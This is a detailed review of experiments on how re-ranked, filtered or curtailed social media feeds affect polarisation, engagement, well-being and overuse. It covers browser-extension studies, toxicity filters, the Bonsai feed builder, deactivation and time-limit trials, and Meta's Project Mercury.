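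A browser extension can't change the feeds in phone apps, where most social media use takes place. If someone does 60% of their scrolling on a phone, removing every hostile post from their browser removes only about 40% of the hostile posts they see. These experiments therefore recruit people who use social media on a computer, and probably still underestimate what the same change would do across all devices. The platform also chooses which posts the extension receives. Researchers can rearrange those posts, but they have to find any better ones elsewhere.

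### More and less hostility on X

In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024, published in *Science* in 2025), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues varied how much political hostility people saw on X. A language model checked each political post for eight attitudes, including dislike of the other party's supporters, support for political violence and opposition to cooperation between the parties. Posts that expressed at least four counted as hostile. These posts made up 10.6% of what participants viewed before the researchers changed their feeds.

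The study ran in the summer of 2024, during the presidential campaign. The 1,256 people who completed it were American Democrats and Republicans whose feeds contained at least 5% political posts. For three days, all participants kept their usual feeds. For the next seven, the extension altered the treatment groups' feeds in two parallel experiments, each with its own control group. In one, it moved hostile posts far down the feed, which cut exposure to them by 91%. In the other, it inserted hostile posts that matched the participant's politics, taken from other participants' feeds, which raised exposure by 23%.

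| Outcome, on scales from 0 to 100 | Less hostility | More hostility |
|---|---|---|
| Warmth towards the other party, after the experiment | +2.1 | −2.5 |
| Warmth towards the other party, asked within the feed | +3.2 | −2.6 |
| Anger, asked within the feed | −5.1 | +5.1 |
| Sadness, asked within the feed | −3.7 | +4.4 |

All of these effects were statistically significant, but those on warmth after the experiment only barely, and the true effect on warmth in either experiment could be close to zero. However, the two experiments changed exposure in opposite directions and found opposite effects, which makes chance a less likely explanation. Piccardi and colleagues compare the shift of about two degrees to the growth in hostility between American partisans over three years. They did not test whether the shift lasted.

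The effects were not closely proportional to the changes in people's feeds. Someone who views the study's average of 158 posts a day would normally see about 17 hostile ones. The first experiment removed about 15 of these and the second added about four, yet both changed people's feelings by similar amounts. Hostile posts from one's own side may have an unusually strong effect, or the estimates may be too rough to compare.

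For user welfare, the falls in anger and sadness matter more than the change in warmth towards opponents. People reported these emotions while scrolling, so their answers are good evidence about momentary feelings. The benefit seems to have been brief, since there was no significant effect on how often people later said they had felt various emotions on social media that week. Seeing less hostility also did not make people calmer or more excited at the time.

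In the 2020 experiment on Facebook and Instagram, chronological feeds did not clearly change how people felt about the political parties. Walter Quattrociocchi, quoted by Science Media Centre Spain, suggests that changing the mix of political views in a feed often does little, whereas changing the amount of animosity has a measurable effect. This seems plausible because a chronological feed changes much more than the amount of animosity.

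Piccardi and colleagues found no significant effect on engagement and conclude that any effect would probably be small. Their figures don't support the second claim well. People reposted 0.46% of posts in the less hostile feed, 38% less than the 0.74% in its control group. In the other experiment, the rate was 1.07% with added hostility, about double the 0.52% without it. Likes were 16% lower in the first experiment and 22% higher in the second. With so few reposts per person, these differences could be due to chance, but they would matter a great deal to a platform if they were real.

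### Five rankers on three platforms

Stray and colleagues ran a much larger and longer experiment. From September 2024 to February 2025, they compared a control group of 2,729 people with five groups of roughly 1,300 to 1,450, each given a different ranking algorithm, or "ranker", on Facebook, X and Reddit. The researchers chose two of the rankers, and the other three won a competition judged by academics.

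- *Uprank Bridging* moved posts and comments up if they showed qualities such as compassion, curiosity, respect and reasoning. It used classifiers from Jigsaw, a Google unit that helped to fund the study.
- *Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic* did the same, but also moved posts down for insults, threats, fearmongering, moral outrage and the like.
- *Challenging Stereotypes* replaced the most political fifth of the feed, mostly with posts that contradict what people expect of Democrats or Republicans, such as a well-known liberal expressing doubts about immigration.
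- *Diverse Approval* replaced political posts with ones that a language model expected both average Democrats and average Republicans to find valuable, interesting and engaging.
- *Add News* inserted stories from 95 reliable outlets with varied politics, matched to topics in the user's feed. It removed nothing.

The second ranker's formula is simple enough to write out:

score = average bridging score − ½ × average divisiveness score − ½ × average toxicity score

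Suppose one post describes a neighbour's redundancy with great sympathy but calls her employer a parasite. It scores 0.6 for bridging, 0.5 for divisiveness and 0.5 for toxicity. Another post politely asks about bus times and scores 0.2 for bridging and 0 for the other two. *Uprank Bridging* would put the sympathetic post first. The ranker that also penalises divisiveness and toxicity would lower that post's score to 0.1 and put the bus question first. In practice, both rankers moved the average post by about 30% of the batch's length, or 15 places in a batch of 50.

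The table shows each ranker's effects, with statistically significant ones in bold. The polarisation index combines people's feelings towards each party with how comfortable they would be having friends from it. A negative number means less polarisation.

| Ranker | Polarisation (SD) | Positive experiences (SD) | Well-being (SD) | Time on all three platforms (minutes a day) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
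| Uprank Bridging | −0.015 | −0.025 | −0.006 | −0.26 |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | **−0.042** | −0.016 | +0.003 | −0.06 |
| Challenging Stereotypes | −0.020 | **−0.064** | +0.013 | +0.06 |
| Diverse Approval | −0.011 | −0.010 | −0.013 | **−0.30** |
| Add News | **−0.044** | **−0.068** | −0.016 | −0.03 |
| All five together | **−0.027** | **−0.038** | −0.003 | −0.19 |

A polarisation effect of 0.027 SD would move a person from the 50th percentile to about the 49th. The gap between how warmly people felt towards their own party and the other party shrank by about 1.5 degrees, out of an average of 40. This result is less certain than the one for the whole index because its 95% confidence interval just includes zero.

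The 1.5 degrees is a change in the gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other party, while the 2.1 degrees in the earlier experiment on X was a rise in warmth towards the other party. Stray and colleagues describe the two figures as similar, but the gap seems to have narrowed partly because people cooled towards their own party, so their warmth towards the other party probably rose by less than 1.5 degrees. It is debatable whether cooling towards one's own party counts as an improvement.

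### Slightly worse experiences, unchanged well-being

The researchers also asked whether, in the past two weeks, people had made a meaningful connection on each platform, learned something useful, seen something that affected them negatively, or seen something bad for the world. Answers became slightly worse overall. This result received less attention than the fall in polarisation, but the evidence for it is stronger. It is about three standard errors from zero, compared with a little over two for polarisation. The difference matters because testing ten main outcomes makes it more likely that at least one will appear significant by chance.

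Two rankers account for most of the harm to users' experiences. Stray and colleagues suggest that news is often unpleasant, that people dislike having their preconceptions contradicted, and that the rankers may have displaced posts from accounts people follow. The last explanation fits the results poorly, because *Add News* deleted nothing and *Diverse Approval* replaced many posts without a clear effect on experiences. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge's *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*, written by the lead author, adds that the team had no real chance to test the rankers on users and improve them first. A company would normally do that, so some of the harm might be avoidable.

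The experiment found no effect on well-being. The researchers asked people how often they had felt cheerful, calm, active, rested and interested in their daily lives, and the 95% confidence interval for the combined effect runs from about −0.04 to +0.03 SD. By the final survey in January, the altered feeds had been running for three to four months. The experiment therefore gives fairly strong evidence that these changes to desktop feeds had little effect on the average participant's mood.

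The lead author expects the rankers would reduce polarisation more if a platform adopted them, because they would also reach phones, less polarised users would share less polarising material, and politicians and journalists would have a reason to change what they post. These arguments are reasonable, but at least the first applies equally to the side effects. If covering phones doubled the fall in polarisation, it might also double the fall in positive experiences.

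### Without sacrificing engagement?

The paper's full title promises to reduce polarisation "without sacrificing engagement". Its headline figures for time spent give that claim only partial support.

| Platform | Average desktop time per day | Change | Change as a percentage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 5.6 minutes | −0.37 minutes | −7% |
| X | 3.0 minutes | +0.32 minutes | +11% |
| Reddit | 1.8 minutes | −0.20 minutes | −11% |
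| All three | 8.7 minutes | −0.19 minutes | −2% |

The overall fall is not quite statistically significant, and plausible values range from a loss of about 5% to no change. But no company owns all three platforms, so a gain at X is unlikely to reassure Facebook's owner about losing 7% of desktop time. That 7% is still much less than the loss of about a fifth when Facebook users switched to a chronological feed in 2020.

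The gain on X may also depend on the changes to the other two feeds, because the extension altered all three at once. Among people who had not used X before the intervention, time on Facebook hardly changed. One explanation is that some people who used both moved from Facebook to X. If so, X might gain less from adopting a ranker while Facebook's feed stayed the same.

The supplement's time effects for all five rankers together may well describe only the two Jigsaw rankers. The two sets of figures match to within a thousandth of a minute on every platform, which is hard to believe because *Diverse Approval* reduced time on X by half a minute. Averaging the five rankers' separate effects in proportion to group size gives −0.29 minutes on Facebook, +0.13 on X and −0.11 on Reddit, though this is only a rough check because some rankers ran for longer than others.

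The title's claim is better supported for the two rankers that clearly reduced polarisation. Neither had a detectable effect on total time across the three platforms, although both reduced time on Facebook by nearly 0.4 minutes a day. Stray and colleagues argue convincingly that a platform's current ranking may not be the best one, even for its own business.

### Who stayed in the experiment

About 255,000 people took a short screening survey, and 17,095 of them installed the extension. The study included the 9,386 who kept it for at least a week and completed a survey. Only 5,700 people answered the survey before the election, and 3,739 answered the one before the inauguration in January.

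Nearly half of the people who installed the extension dropped out, but this can't have biased the comparison between rankers and control. Everyone's feed kept its original order for at least the first 14 days, so those who left in the first week had never seen a re-ranked feed. They may have disliked the delay, worried about privacy or, as the researchers suspect, been confused about when they would be paid. Their departure mainly means that the results describe people patient enough to keep research software on their computers.

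Later dropout is more of a concern because by then the feeds differed. About 53% of those included completed at least one later survey, and the rate was nearly the same in the treatment and control groups. Equal rates don't guarantee that the same kinds of people stayed. If *Add News* drove away people who hate politics while the ordinary feed drove away people who were busy at work, the remaining groups could differ in outlook. The researchers found no sign of this in people's demographics, social media use or initial polarisation. They also compared each person's answers with that person's earlier ones, which removes fixed differences between people. Still, the effect was only 0.027 SD, so a slight unmeasured difference between those who stayed in each group would be enough to matter.

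### Hiding toxic posts and comments

Other experiments have removed hostile posts instead of moving them down the feed, where users can still scroll to them. Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2025), in *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media*, recruited 742 people and, after a two-week baseline, hid toxic text from half of them on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube for six weeks. "Toxic" here means rude, disrespectful or unreasonable enough that it might make someone leave a discussion. The software hid anything it predicted at least three in ten human raters would call toxic, which came to 7% of posts, comments and replies.

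Participants engaged less with the filtered platforms. An index of time, reactions, posts, clicks and similar measures fell by 0.054 SD. Time on Facebook fell by 1.3 minutes a day, or 9%, and participants saw 27% fewer advertisements there. They also spent 1.8 minutes more per day on other websites, mainly other social media such as Reddit, so the filter seems to have shifted their scrolling to other sites more than it reduced the total. The toxicity of what they wrote fell by 30% on Facebook and 25% on Twitter, although the extension did not filter their own posts.

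The control group saw every post, so in principle some of the fall could come from seeing fewer posts rather than less toxicity. The researchers addressed this with a separate survey experiment on 4,120 people that did not shorten anyone's feed. Those who saw more toxic posts were 6.1 percentage points more likely to open the comments, an increase of 18%, although doing so earned them nothing.

In the same survey, people stated how much money they would want for reading more posts like these. There was suggestive evidence that they wanted more for a hateful post than for a similar neutral one. They wanted no more for a post that merely contained swearing than for a cleaner version, and they found the post with swearing more entertaining. A platform can't tell from clicks on comments whether someone is enjoying a rude joke or can't look away from an ugly argument. In the second case, engagement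 rises as welfare falls, as it does with moreish content in the two-minds model.

### When a cleaner feed made people feel worse

*Social Media Toxicity and Mental Health* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Capozza and colleagues, 2026) found that people felt worse when hostile posts were removed from their feeds. The study's extension hid toxic posts and comments on Facebook, X and Reddit for six weeks, using much the same threshold. One of the two treatment conditions also hid language that dehumanizes opponents. One control group saw everything, and the other had a similar share of posts and comments hidden at random, to test whether any effect came from a shorter feed.

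The filter reduced the toxic share of what people saw from 7.75% to 0.05%. The researchers measured symptoms of anxiety and depression with two questionnaires that doctors use for screening. Compared with the control groups, people with filtered feeds had:

- 0.15 SD more symptoms overall, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.05 to 0.25
- an anxiety score 0.7 points higher, on a scale of 21
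- a depression score 1.0 point higher, on a scale of 27
- a 12-percentage-point greater chance of having at least moderate symptoms of one or the other, when about 31% of the sample had started above that line.

Hiding posts at random had no clear effect, and the point estimate was a slight improvement, so losing posts in general doesn't seem to be the problem. The increase in symptoms was still 0.13 SD at twelve weeks, though that estimate is less precise. People with filtered feeds were no more likely than the others to say their experience of social media had changed.

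The researchers' explanation is that toxic posts also show users that other people are around. Suppose Marta's cousin spends an evening on Facebook angrily criticizing the council about parking. A filter that hides his posts spares Marta some irritation, but it also hides what he is doing and cares about, along with the friends who argued with him.

The best evidence for this account is that loneliness rose by 0.34 SD, the largest effect on any possible mechanism the researchers measured. Anger did not clearly fall. Symptoms also rose more among people whose feeds contained more posts by ordinary acquaintances and fewer by public figures or organisations. The estimated effect was 0.17 SD for people who mainly used Facebook and 0.21 SD for those who mainly used X, but only 0.01 SD for those who mainly used Reddit, where people gather around topics and often don't know one another.

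These patterns fit together well, but each is fairly weak alone. The loneliness figure comes from 342 survey responses, or about 171 people at two responses each, because the researchers added the question partway through the study. When they included later answers from the first wave, the effect shrank to 0.21 SD. The number of friends in people's feeds was not randomly assigned, so people with more friends in their feeds may differ in other ways. A direct test would hide toxic posts by acquaintances from one group and toxic posts by public figures from another. If people feel lonelier because they lose the company of acquaintances, loneliness should rise mostly in the first group.

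The main result also needs replication. The analysis includes only 664 of the 1,394 people who enrolled, although dropout was similar in all conditions. The effect is large for such a modest change. The filter hid only about one post in thirteen, and only on desktop computers, yet Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues point out that the effect is about a third of the benefit another trial found from four weeks with a mindfulness app.

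This result is also hard to reconcile with the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, where the ranker that moved toxic posts down left well-being unchanged, and a decline of 0.15 SD lies far outside that group's confidence interval. But the two studies measured different outcomes, one good moods and the other clinical symptoms, and users can still find a post that has dropped fifteen places. If users feel worse because they lose their friends' company, hiding a friend's rant should do more harm than delaying it. The true effect of hiding may also be nearer to 0.05 SD than to 0.15.

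None of these experiments found that a less hostile feed made people feel better after they stopped scrolling. People who want platforms to reduce hostility can still cite benefits to others, such as warmer feelings between parties or fewer toxic comments, but they can't assume that the user will feel better too.

Hiding toxic posts reduced engagement in one of the two filtering studies and worsened symptoms in the other. If both results hold, some engagement with toxic posts reflected something that benefited people, so not all of it was a mistake for a better objective to correct. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues suggest labelling toxic posts and letting users decide whether to open them, or moderating posts from acquaintances more lightly than those from influencers and institutions.

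### Feeds built from users' own descriptions

These experiments all applied one idea of a better feed to everyone in a group. An alternative is to ask each person what they want. *Bonsai* (El Malki, Monroy-Hernández and colleagues, 2025) presents a system built at Princeton that turns a user's written description into a feed on the social network Bluesky. Because Bluesky lets outsiders supply feeds, users can select their Bonsai feeds in the ordinary Bluesky app, without a browser extension.

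Marta might write that she wants help with her kitchen, some easy Portuguese and news from friends, and no road rage. Bonsai would then go through four stages:

1. *Planning.* A language model turns the description into a list of suggested accounts, searches and existing feeds, and a list of things to include or limit. Marta can edit both.
2. *Sourcing.* The system collects recent posts from those sources.
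3. *Curating.* A language model scores each post from 0 to 10 against her instructions. A post she would strongly prefer gets 8 to 10, and one she never wants to see gets 0 and disappears.
4. *Ranking.* The system ranks the posts separately by relevance, recency and popularity, then combines the three rankings using weights that Marta chooses.

Popularity is still measured by likes, reposts and replies, but the user can decide how much it affects her feed's ranking. Unlike with a single toxicity threshold, she could also ask to see all her cousin's posts, even bad-tempered ones, while keeping strangers' quarrels out.

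El Malki and colleagues gave Bonsai to 15 Bluesky users for a median of 11 days and interviewed them before and after. Participants said it helped them find new things, avoid irrelevant or toxic posts, and separate what they wanted from what they would merely react to. Independent raters judged that 70% of a sample of posts were relevant to the user's instructions and that 7% were posts the user had asked not to see.

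The study is evidence that a feed based on users' written instructions can work, but not that it leaves people better off. It had no control group and did not measure well-being, loneliness or regret. All but one of the participants were academics, who may be unusually willing to write instructions for their social media. A written description also records a stated or ideal preference, so people may ask for a more studious feed than they will keep using. Use varied widely, with one participant loading the feed eight times a week and another 264 times.

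A larger trial may soon be easier to run. According to Prosocial Ranking Challenge, several members of its team are building GreenEarth, an open-source project that will let people on Bluesky and related apps create and use feeds of this kind. Researchers could randomly assign volunteers either a feed built from their own description or a standard one, then compare how many in each group still use their feed months later.

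The effort of building a feed may limit how many people do it. Some of Bonsai's users enjoyed the process, but others found it tiring to work out what they wanted and put it into words, which an engagement-based feed doesn't require. From these comments, El Malki and colleagues saw promise in a hybrid, in which people state their broad intentions and the software infers the rest from their clicks.

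## Experiments that pay or ask people to use platforms less

A user can say exactly which posts they want and still spend more time on them than they would endorse. Researchers can't detect this overuse from engagement data, so they have looked for it by paying people to leave a platform, offering them ways to limit their own use, or asking them to cut down.

### Four weeks without Facebook

In autumn 2018, Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues asked 2,743 American Facebook users how much money they would need to deactivate their accounts for four weeks. The median answer was $100 and the mean was $180. People had a reason to answer honestly because their answers helped determine whether the researchers would pay them to deactivate.

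The main comparison in *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020) covered roughly 1,700 people who were willing to deactivate Facebook for $102 or less. The researchers paid a random share of them $102 to do so, and the rest used it as usual. Those who deactivated gained about an hour a day. They spent more time watching television alone and seeing friends and family, and they did not switch to other social media. They also knew less about the news, and their views on political issues became less polarised.

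Among people paid to use Facebook less, well-being rose by 0.09 standard deviations on an index that included happiness, life satisfaction, depression and anxiety. Several weeks after the payments ended, they still used Facebook's phone app 22% less than the control group did.

Two larger experiments before the 2020 US election found smaller benefits. *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2026) compared people who deactivated their accounts for six weeks with a control group who did so for only the first week. The longer break improved an index of happiness, depression and anxiety by 0.060 SD for Facebook users and 0.041 SD for Instagram users. These figures slightly understate the benefit of leaving if the control group's week away did any lasting good.

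The Facebook effect seemed to come from people over 35, and the Instagram effect from women under 25. These breakdowns were exploratory, so they are better treated as hypotheses to test than as findings about who should quit.

### A high price and a better mood

The two figures describe different people, which partly explains why people would demand $100 to give up a platform and then feel better without it. Everyone named a price, but the well-being comparison left out those who wanted more than $102, who presumably had the most to lose. The mean price of $180 includes them.

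The price also reflects things that a mood questionnaire does not measure. Someone who leaves Facebook may miss photographs of a new nephew or the date of a neighbourhood meeting, so she could feel a little calmer all month and still think she had lost more than she gained. At an hour a day, four weeks of use is 28 hours, so the median price is about $3.60 an hour, which is not an unreasonable amount for keeping up with friends and the news.

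People may also misjudge what life without Facebook will be like. Deactivating Facebook lowered the price people later put on it, which suggests that some had overvalued it. But the drop was small relative to the original prices, so misjudgement probably explains only part of those prices.

Economists who trust people's choices would give the price more weight because it involves real money, while psychologists might prefer the index. The experiment doesn't establish which measure is better, but it shows that a researcher who used only one would have reached a much more confident conclusion about Facebook than the evidence allows.

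The fall in later use is hard to interpret for a similar reason. People may have discovered that they preferred less Facebook, or they may just have lost the habit of opening it. Losing the habit doesn't tell us whether they wanted to be rid of it.

### Separating habit from self-control

In *Digital Addiction* (2022), Allcott, Gentzkow and Song designed an experiment to measure habit formation and self-control problems separately. Habit formation means using an app more today makes people use it more later. People have a self-control problem when they use the app more than they planned to. Someone can have either without the other. For example, a runner can have a firm habit and not regret it.

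The 2020 experiment included 1,933 American adults. It covered Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers, so its figures for "social media" include some ordinary browsing. To measure habit, the researchers offered a random group $2.50 for each hour they cut from their use. The Hamilton Project's *Digital addiction* (2026) explains that the study ran in three-week periods and that people learned about the bonus one full period before it took effect.

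| Period | Situation of the bonus group | What their use can show |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | They know a bonus is coming | Whether they foresee their own habits |
| 3 | They earn $2.50 per hour of reduction | How strongly they respond to a price |
| 4 and 5 | The bonus has ended | Whether lower use persists as a habit |

People cut their use by 56 minutes a day while the bonus lasted. They still used the apps 19 minutes a day less over the next three weeks and 12 minutes a day less over the three weeks after that. Because the bonus had ended, this lasting reduction is evidence of habit.

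The waiting period before the bonus began tested whether people anticipate that their habits will persist. Someone who did would start cutting down during the wait, because a weaker habit would make the bonus easier to earn. Participants did little of this, and the researchers concluded that people mostly overlook how today's use affects tomorrow's.

To measure self-control problems, the researchers gave another random group an app for setting daily time limits on each of their other apps. Participants chose the limits themselves, received no payment for setting them, and usually could not override them immediately. Suppose Marta decides at breakfast to allow herself 45 minutes of videos. If she trusted herself to stop, the limit would be useless to her, since it can only prevent her from watching when she wants to watch. Setting one is therefore a sign that she expects to want more in the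 evening than she now thinks she should have.

The limits reduced use by 22 minutes a day, or 16%. Judging by how people responded to the bonus, and assuming they respond in proportion to price, a charge of $1 an hour would reduce use by about the same amount.

### How 16% becomes 31%

Using a model fitted to the experiment, Allcott and colleagues estimate that self-control problems cause 31% of social media use, nearly twice the 16% reduction that the limits produced. The estimate is higher because people were partly unaware of their self-control problems, so they would have set limits that were too loose, and because overuse strengthens the habit that leads to more overuse. A Brookings policy brief (2026) accordingly attributes about a third of use to self-control problems and habit together.

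For someone who spends two and a half hours a day on these apps, 31% is about three quarters of an hour. The figure is a share of time, so it does not mean that a third of users are addicted. The exact figure may not hold for TikTok, which the study did not cover, or for an ordinary year, since the study took place in 2020, the first year of the pandemic.

The 16% figure is more reliable because it comes directly from random assignment, while the 31% figure also depends on how the model represents temptation. Both depend on treating people's advance preferences as the ones that count, as the two-minds model does with its reflective process. This is easier to defend here than it would be with survey answers because people accepted a real restriction.

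Tools like this do little good if few people turn them on. Court documents showed that 1.8% of teenagers on Instagram used its voluntary "Take a Break" feature, and Instagram's head, Adam Mosseri, testified that it had helped less than the company hoped (Stanciuc 2026, *Adam Mosseri testified that Instagram’s Take a Break feature helped less*). Take-up may have been low because few teenagers want to cut down, or because many are unaware that they have a self-control problem or doubt that a reminder would stop them. In *Digital Addiction*, the researchers set up the limits on participants' phones themselves and made them hard to get around.

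### When people would pay for everyone to leave

In the deactivation experiments, Facebook users left the platform while their friends stayed. *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2025) measured how much this matters by asking college students about TikTok and Instagram, with real money at stake. Students said how much they would need to be paid to give up their own account for four weeks while other students kept theirs. They also said how much they would need to be paid, or would be willing to pay, if the other students at their college gave up theirs as well.

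In the 2023 version of the paper, Bursztyn and colleagues reported that users wanted about $59 to leave TikTok and $47 to leave Instagram if other users stayed. Both platforms therefore look valuable by the usual method. But the average user would have paid $28 for everyone, including themselves, to leave TikTok, and $10 for everyone to leave Instagram.

A small example shows how the same person can hold both views. In a hypothetical college, all 100 students use an app. The values below compare each situation with a college where the app doesn't exist.

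| Situation | Value to one student |
|---|---|
| Nobody uses the app | $0 |
| Everyone uses it, including her | −$10 |
| Everyone else uses it and she doesn't | −$50 |

A student would need $40 to quit the app on her own, because quitting would take her from −$10 to −$50. Each of the 100 students is $10 worse off than if the app had never existed, a total loss of $1,000, and would pay up to $10 to have it removed for everyone. Yet adding up the $40 payments would value the app at $4,000. Individual demand gives the wrong answer because it measures the value of using the app relative to being left out while others use it, when the relevant comparison is with a college where nobody has the app.

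The example also shows how a platform can leave its users worse off than if it had never existed, which Kleinberg and colleagues' two-minds model could not explain. A student can refuse to use the app, but she would still be at a college where other students use it. She can be worse off even without a self-control problem, because using the app is her best choice given what everyone else does.

None of the students had lived in a college without TikTok or Instagram, so their answers about everyone leaving were predictions. They may have imagined long conversations in the dining hall and forgotten that they use the apps to find out about parties. Some may also have enjoyed giving an answer that opposed a company they dislike. A trial that switched off an app for several whole colleges and left it on at others would test whether students still felt the same in the fourth week.

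Bursztyn and colleagues' result means that the earlier deactivation experiments could understate what people would gain from leaving together. A participant who left alone might have missed a month of group plans, which would have offset some of any benefit. If the whole group had left, it would have made those plans elsewhere. Some other losses would be larger if everybody left. A grandmother who sees her grandchildren only on Facebook would lose that contact either way, but if she left alone, someone still on Facebook could pass on the pictures.

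Interviews from British trials of restrictions on young people's social media are consistent with the idea of a trap. The UK government's *Social media restriction pilots* found that lasting effects seemed more likely where restrictions came with education and practical guidance, and where families and schools presented them as a shared norm instead of something imposed on one child. Participants described better sleep, mood and concentration. These self-reports, made during a loud public debate about a ban, are weaker evidence than a comparison of randomly assigned schools would be.

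### Project Mercury

In 2020, Meta and the survey firm Nielsen ran an internal study, code-named Project Mercury, which became public through a lawsuit that American school districts brought against Meta and other platforms. According to internal documents quoted in Carrier Management (2025), people who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety, loneliness and social comparison. The districts allege that Meta then called off further work and told staff that the "existing media narrative" about the company had tainted the findings.

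Some employees disagreed. One wrote that the study "does show causal impact on social comparison", according to Firstpost. Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, responded that the company had stopped the study because its methodology was flawed, The American Bazaar reported. He also said that the people who felt better were those who already believed Facebook was bad for them (Morris, *Allegations against Meta*).

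Stone's objection is serious because it applies to every experiment of this kind. Participants know when they have left Facebook, so these experiments can't use the equivalent of a placebo in a drug trial. If people expect to feel better, some will say that they do. Re-ranking experiments have an advantage here, since participants in the study that hid toxic posts were no more likely than the controls to think their experience had changed.

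The pattern Stone described would also appear if those people were right. Someone who has noticed that Facebook makes her anxious will believe it is bad for her, and will feel better when she leaves. To separate the two explanations, researchers could randomly assign participants to read an article about either the benefits or the drawbacks of quitting before they deactivate. If the benefit came mainly from expectations, it should be larger among those who read about the benefits.

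The public reports don't give the size of the effects, so Mercury adds little to what the published experiments show about Facebook. The direction of its result is also unsurprising, since *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* found the same thing over four weeks. The dispute matters more for judging the value of companies' private research. A methodological flaw is a good reason to repeat a study with a better design, but it doesn't justify keeping the first study secret.

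*Plaintiffs' Corrected Omnibus Opposition to Defendants' Motions for Summary Judgment* (2025) quotes a 2019 message to Mark Zuckerberg that put the prevalence of "problematic use" at 55% for mild cases and 3.1% for severe ones. Lawyers for the districts chose what to quote, and the 55% could depend heavily on how a mild case was defined.

### Daily limits that most people exceeded

In one experiment, researchers offered participants $102 to use social media less, but most people who want to cut back aren't paid to do so. In 2018, Melissa Hunt and colleagues asked students to limit Facebook, Instagram and Snapchat to ten minutes a day each. They found less loneliness, and fewer depressive symptoms among students who began with many. Bradley, Howard and colleagues tried to replicate this in four experiments, published in *Clinical Psychological Science* (2026). The Association for Psychological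 Science describes their work in *For Young Adults, Limiting Social Media Use Doesn’t Improve Well-Being*.

The first three experiments recruited 644 iPhone users under 30, who were spending nearly three hours a day on social media. The researchers randomly assigned them to carry on as usual or to cut down for three weeks, generally to 30 minutes a day. Participants sent screenshots of their screen time and answered weekly questions about depression, anxiety, loneliness and life satisfaction. None of the limits produced a meaningful improvement.

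Hardly anyone kept to the time limits. Of the 346 people in the time-limit groups who provided later data, only 10% stayed under 30 minutes a day for even one week. So the researchers ran a fourth experiment with 229 people, raising the limit to an hour and sending daily reminders. More than half the people with a limit exceeded it on all 21 days, and only two kept to it throughout. Neither use nor well-being differed significantly between the limit group and the control group.

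These experiments are good evidence that telling young adults to cut down doesn't improve their mental health, at least when they don't particularly want to. They are much weaker evidence of what would happen if people did cut down. Suppose keeping to the limit improves well-being by 0.3 SD, a large effect, and one person in ten keeps to it. The group's average then rises by only 0.03 SD, and researchers would need about 17,400 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting that.

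The fourth experiment could reliably detect only a difference of about 0.37 SD, unless the researchers gained precision by adjusting for people's earlier scores. That is four times the benefit people got from leaving Facebook completely. Even if everyone had complied, the experiment would probably have missed an effect as small as that benefit.

The participants who did cut back reported no greater improvement than people who used social media as usual, but this comparison has the selection problem that random assignment was meant to remove. Those who cut back may have had an easy month or been less attached to their phones to begin with. Researchers sometimes avoid this problem by dividing the difference in well-being between the full groups, including people who did not cut back, by the difference in their use. In the fourth experiment, the difference in use was too small for this to give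 a useful answer.

The failure to comply could reflect the self-control problems that *Digital Addiction* measured, if people sincerely meant to cut down. Or they may never have wanted to, and agreed because the study required it. Asking each person beforehand how much they would like to use social media, and comparing the answer with their later use, would help tell these explanations apart. Gentle prompts don't seem to do much in either case. In a TikTok test mentioned in the districts' filing, weekly screen-time updates for minors left time on the app unchanged.

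Limits may work better for people who are already struggling. *Limiting social media to one hour a day reduces loneliness* (Dolan, 2026) found that a one-hour cap reduced loneliness among young adults with symptoms of depression and anxiety. The length of the break may matter too. Ferguson's 2024 review of 27 experiments found an average effect indistinguishable from zero. Thrul, Devkota and colleagues reanalysed it in *Social Media Reduction or Abstinence Interventions Are Providing Mental Health Benefits* and found that experiments lasting at least a week showed improvements, while shorter ones made people feel worse. Perhaps people miss an app most in the first few days. But the experiments also differed in many other ways, so a trial that randomly assigned people to breaks of three days or three weeks would be more convincing.

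### The whole product and its recommender

People who leave Facebook lose its ranked feed, birthday reminders, group discussions, advertisements and a reason to pick up their phones. They also gain an hour a day. A deactivation experiment measures the combined effect of all these changes, and very different individual effects can add up to the same total. The figures below are invented.

| Change caused by leaving | Effect if ranking harms her (SD) | Effect if ranking helps her (SD) |
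|---|---|---|
| Losing the ranking of posts | +0.12 | −0.02 |
| Losing contact with friends | −0.06 | −0.04 |
| Gaining an hour a day | +0.03 | +0.15 |
| **Total** | **+0.09** | **+0.09** |

In the right-hand column, Facebook's recommender does her some good, and the harm comes from the time she spends on the platform. Replacing it with a chronological feed would leave her slightly worse off, unless she found the new feed duller and went to bed earlier as a result. The experiments that altered feeds found no clear improvement in well-being, which fits the right-hand column a little better, but they were too imprecise to rule out a small harm from ranking.

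Experiments with bonuses and limits don't show which part of a platform causes overuse. If 31% of use comes from self-control problems, some of it may be due to ranking, but endless scrolling, notifications and messages from friends could also produce it. The cause matters legally because a company told to fix its design needs to know which part to change. As Brookings notes, the *K.G.M. v. Meta* decision in March 2026 found Meta and Google liable for deliberately designing addictive platforms.

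Researchers could test whether ranking causes much of the overuse by combining the two kinds of experiment. They could randomly give half of a group an engagement-ranked feed and half a chronological one, then offer self-set limits to a random half of each. If ranking does cause much of the overuse, the limits should reduce use by a smaller percentage among people with the chronological feed, who would have less overuse left to prevent. If the percentage is the same for both feeds, changing the ranking rule is unlikely to help people who use the platform more than they want to.
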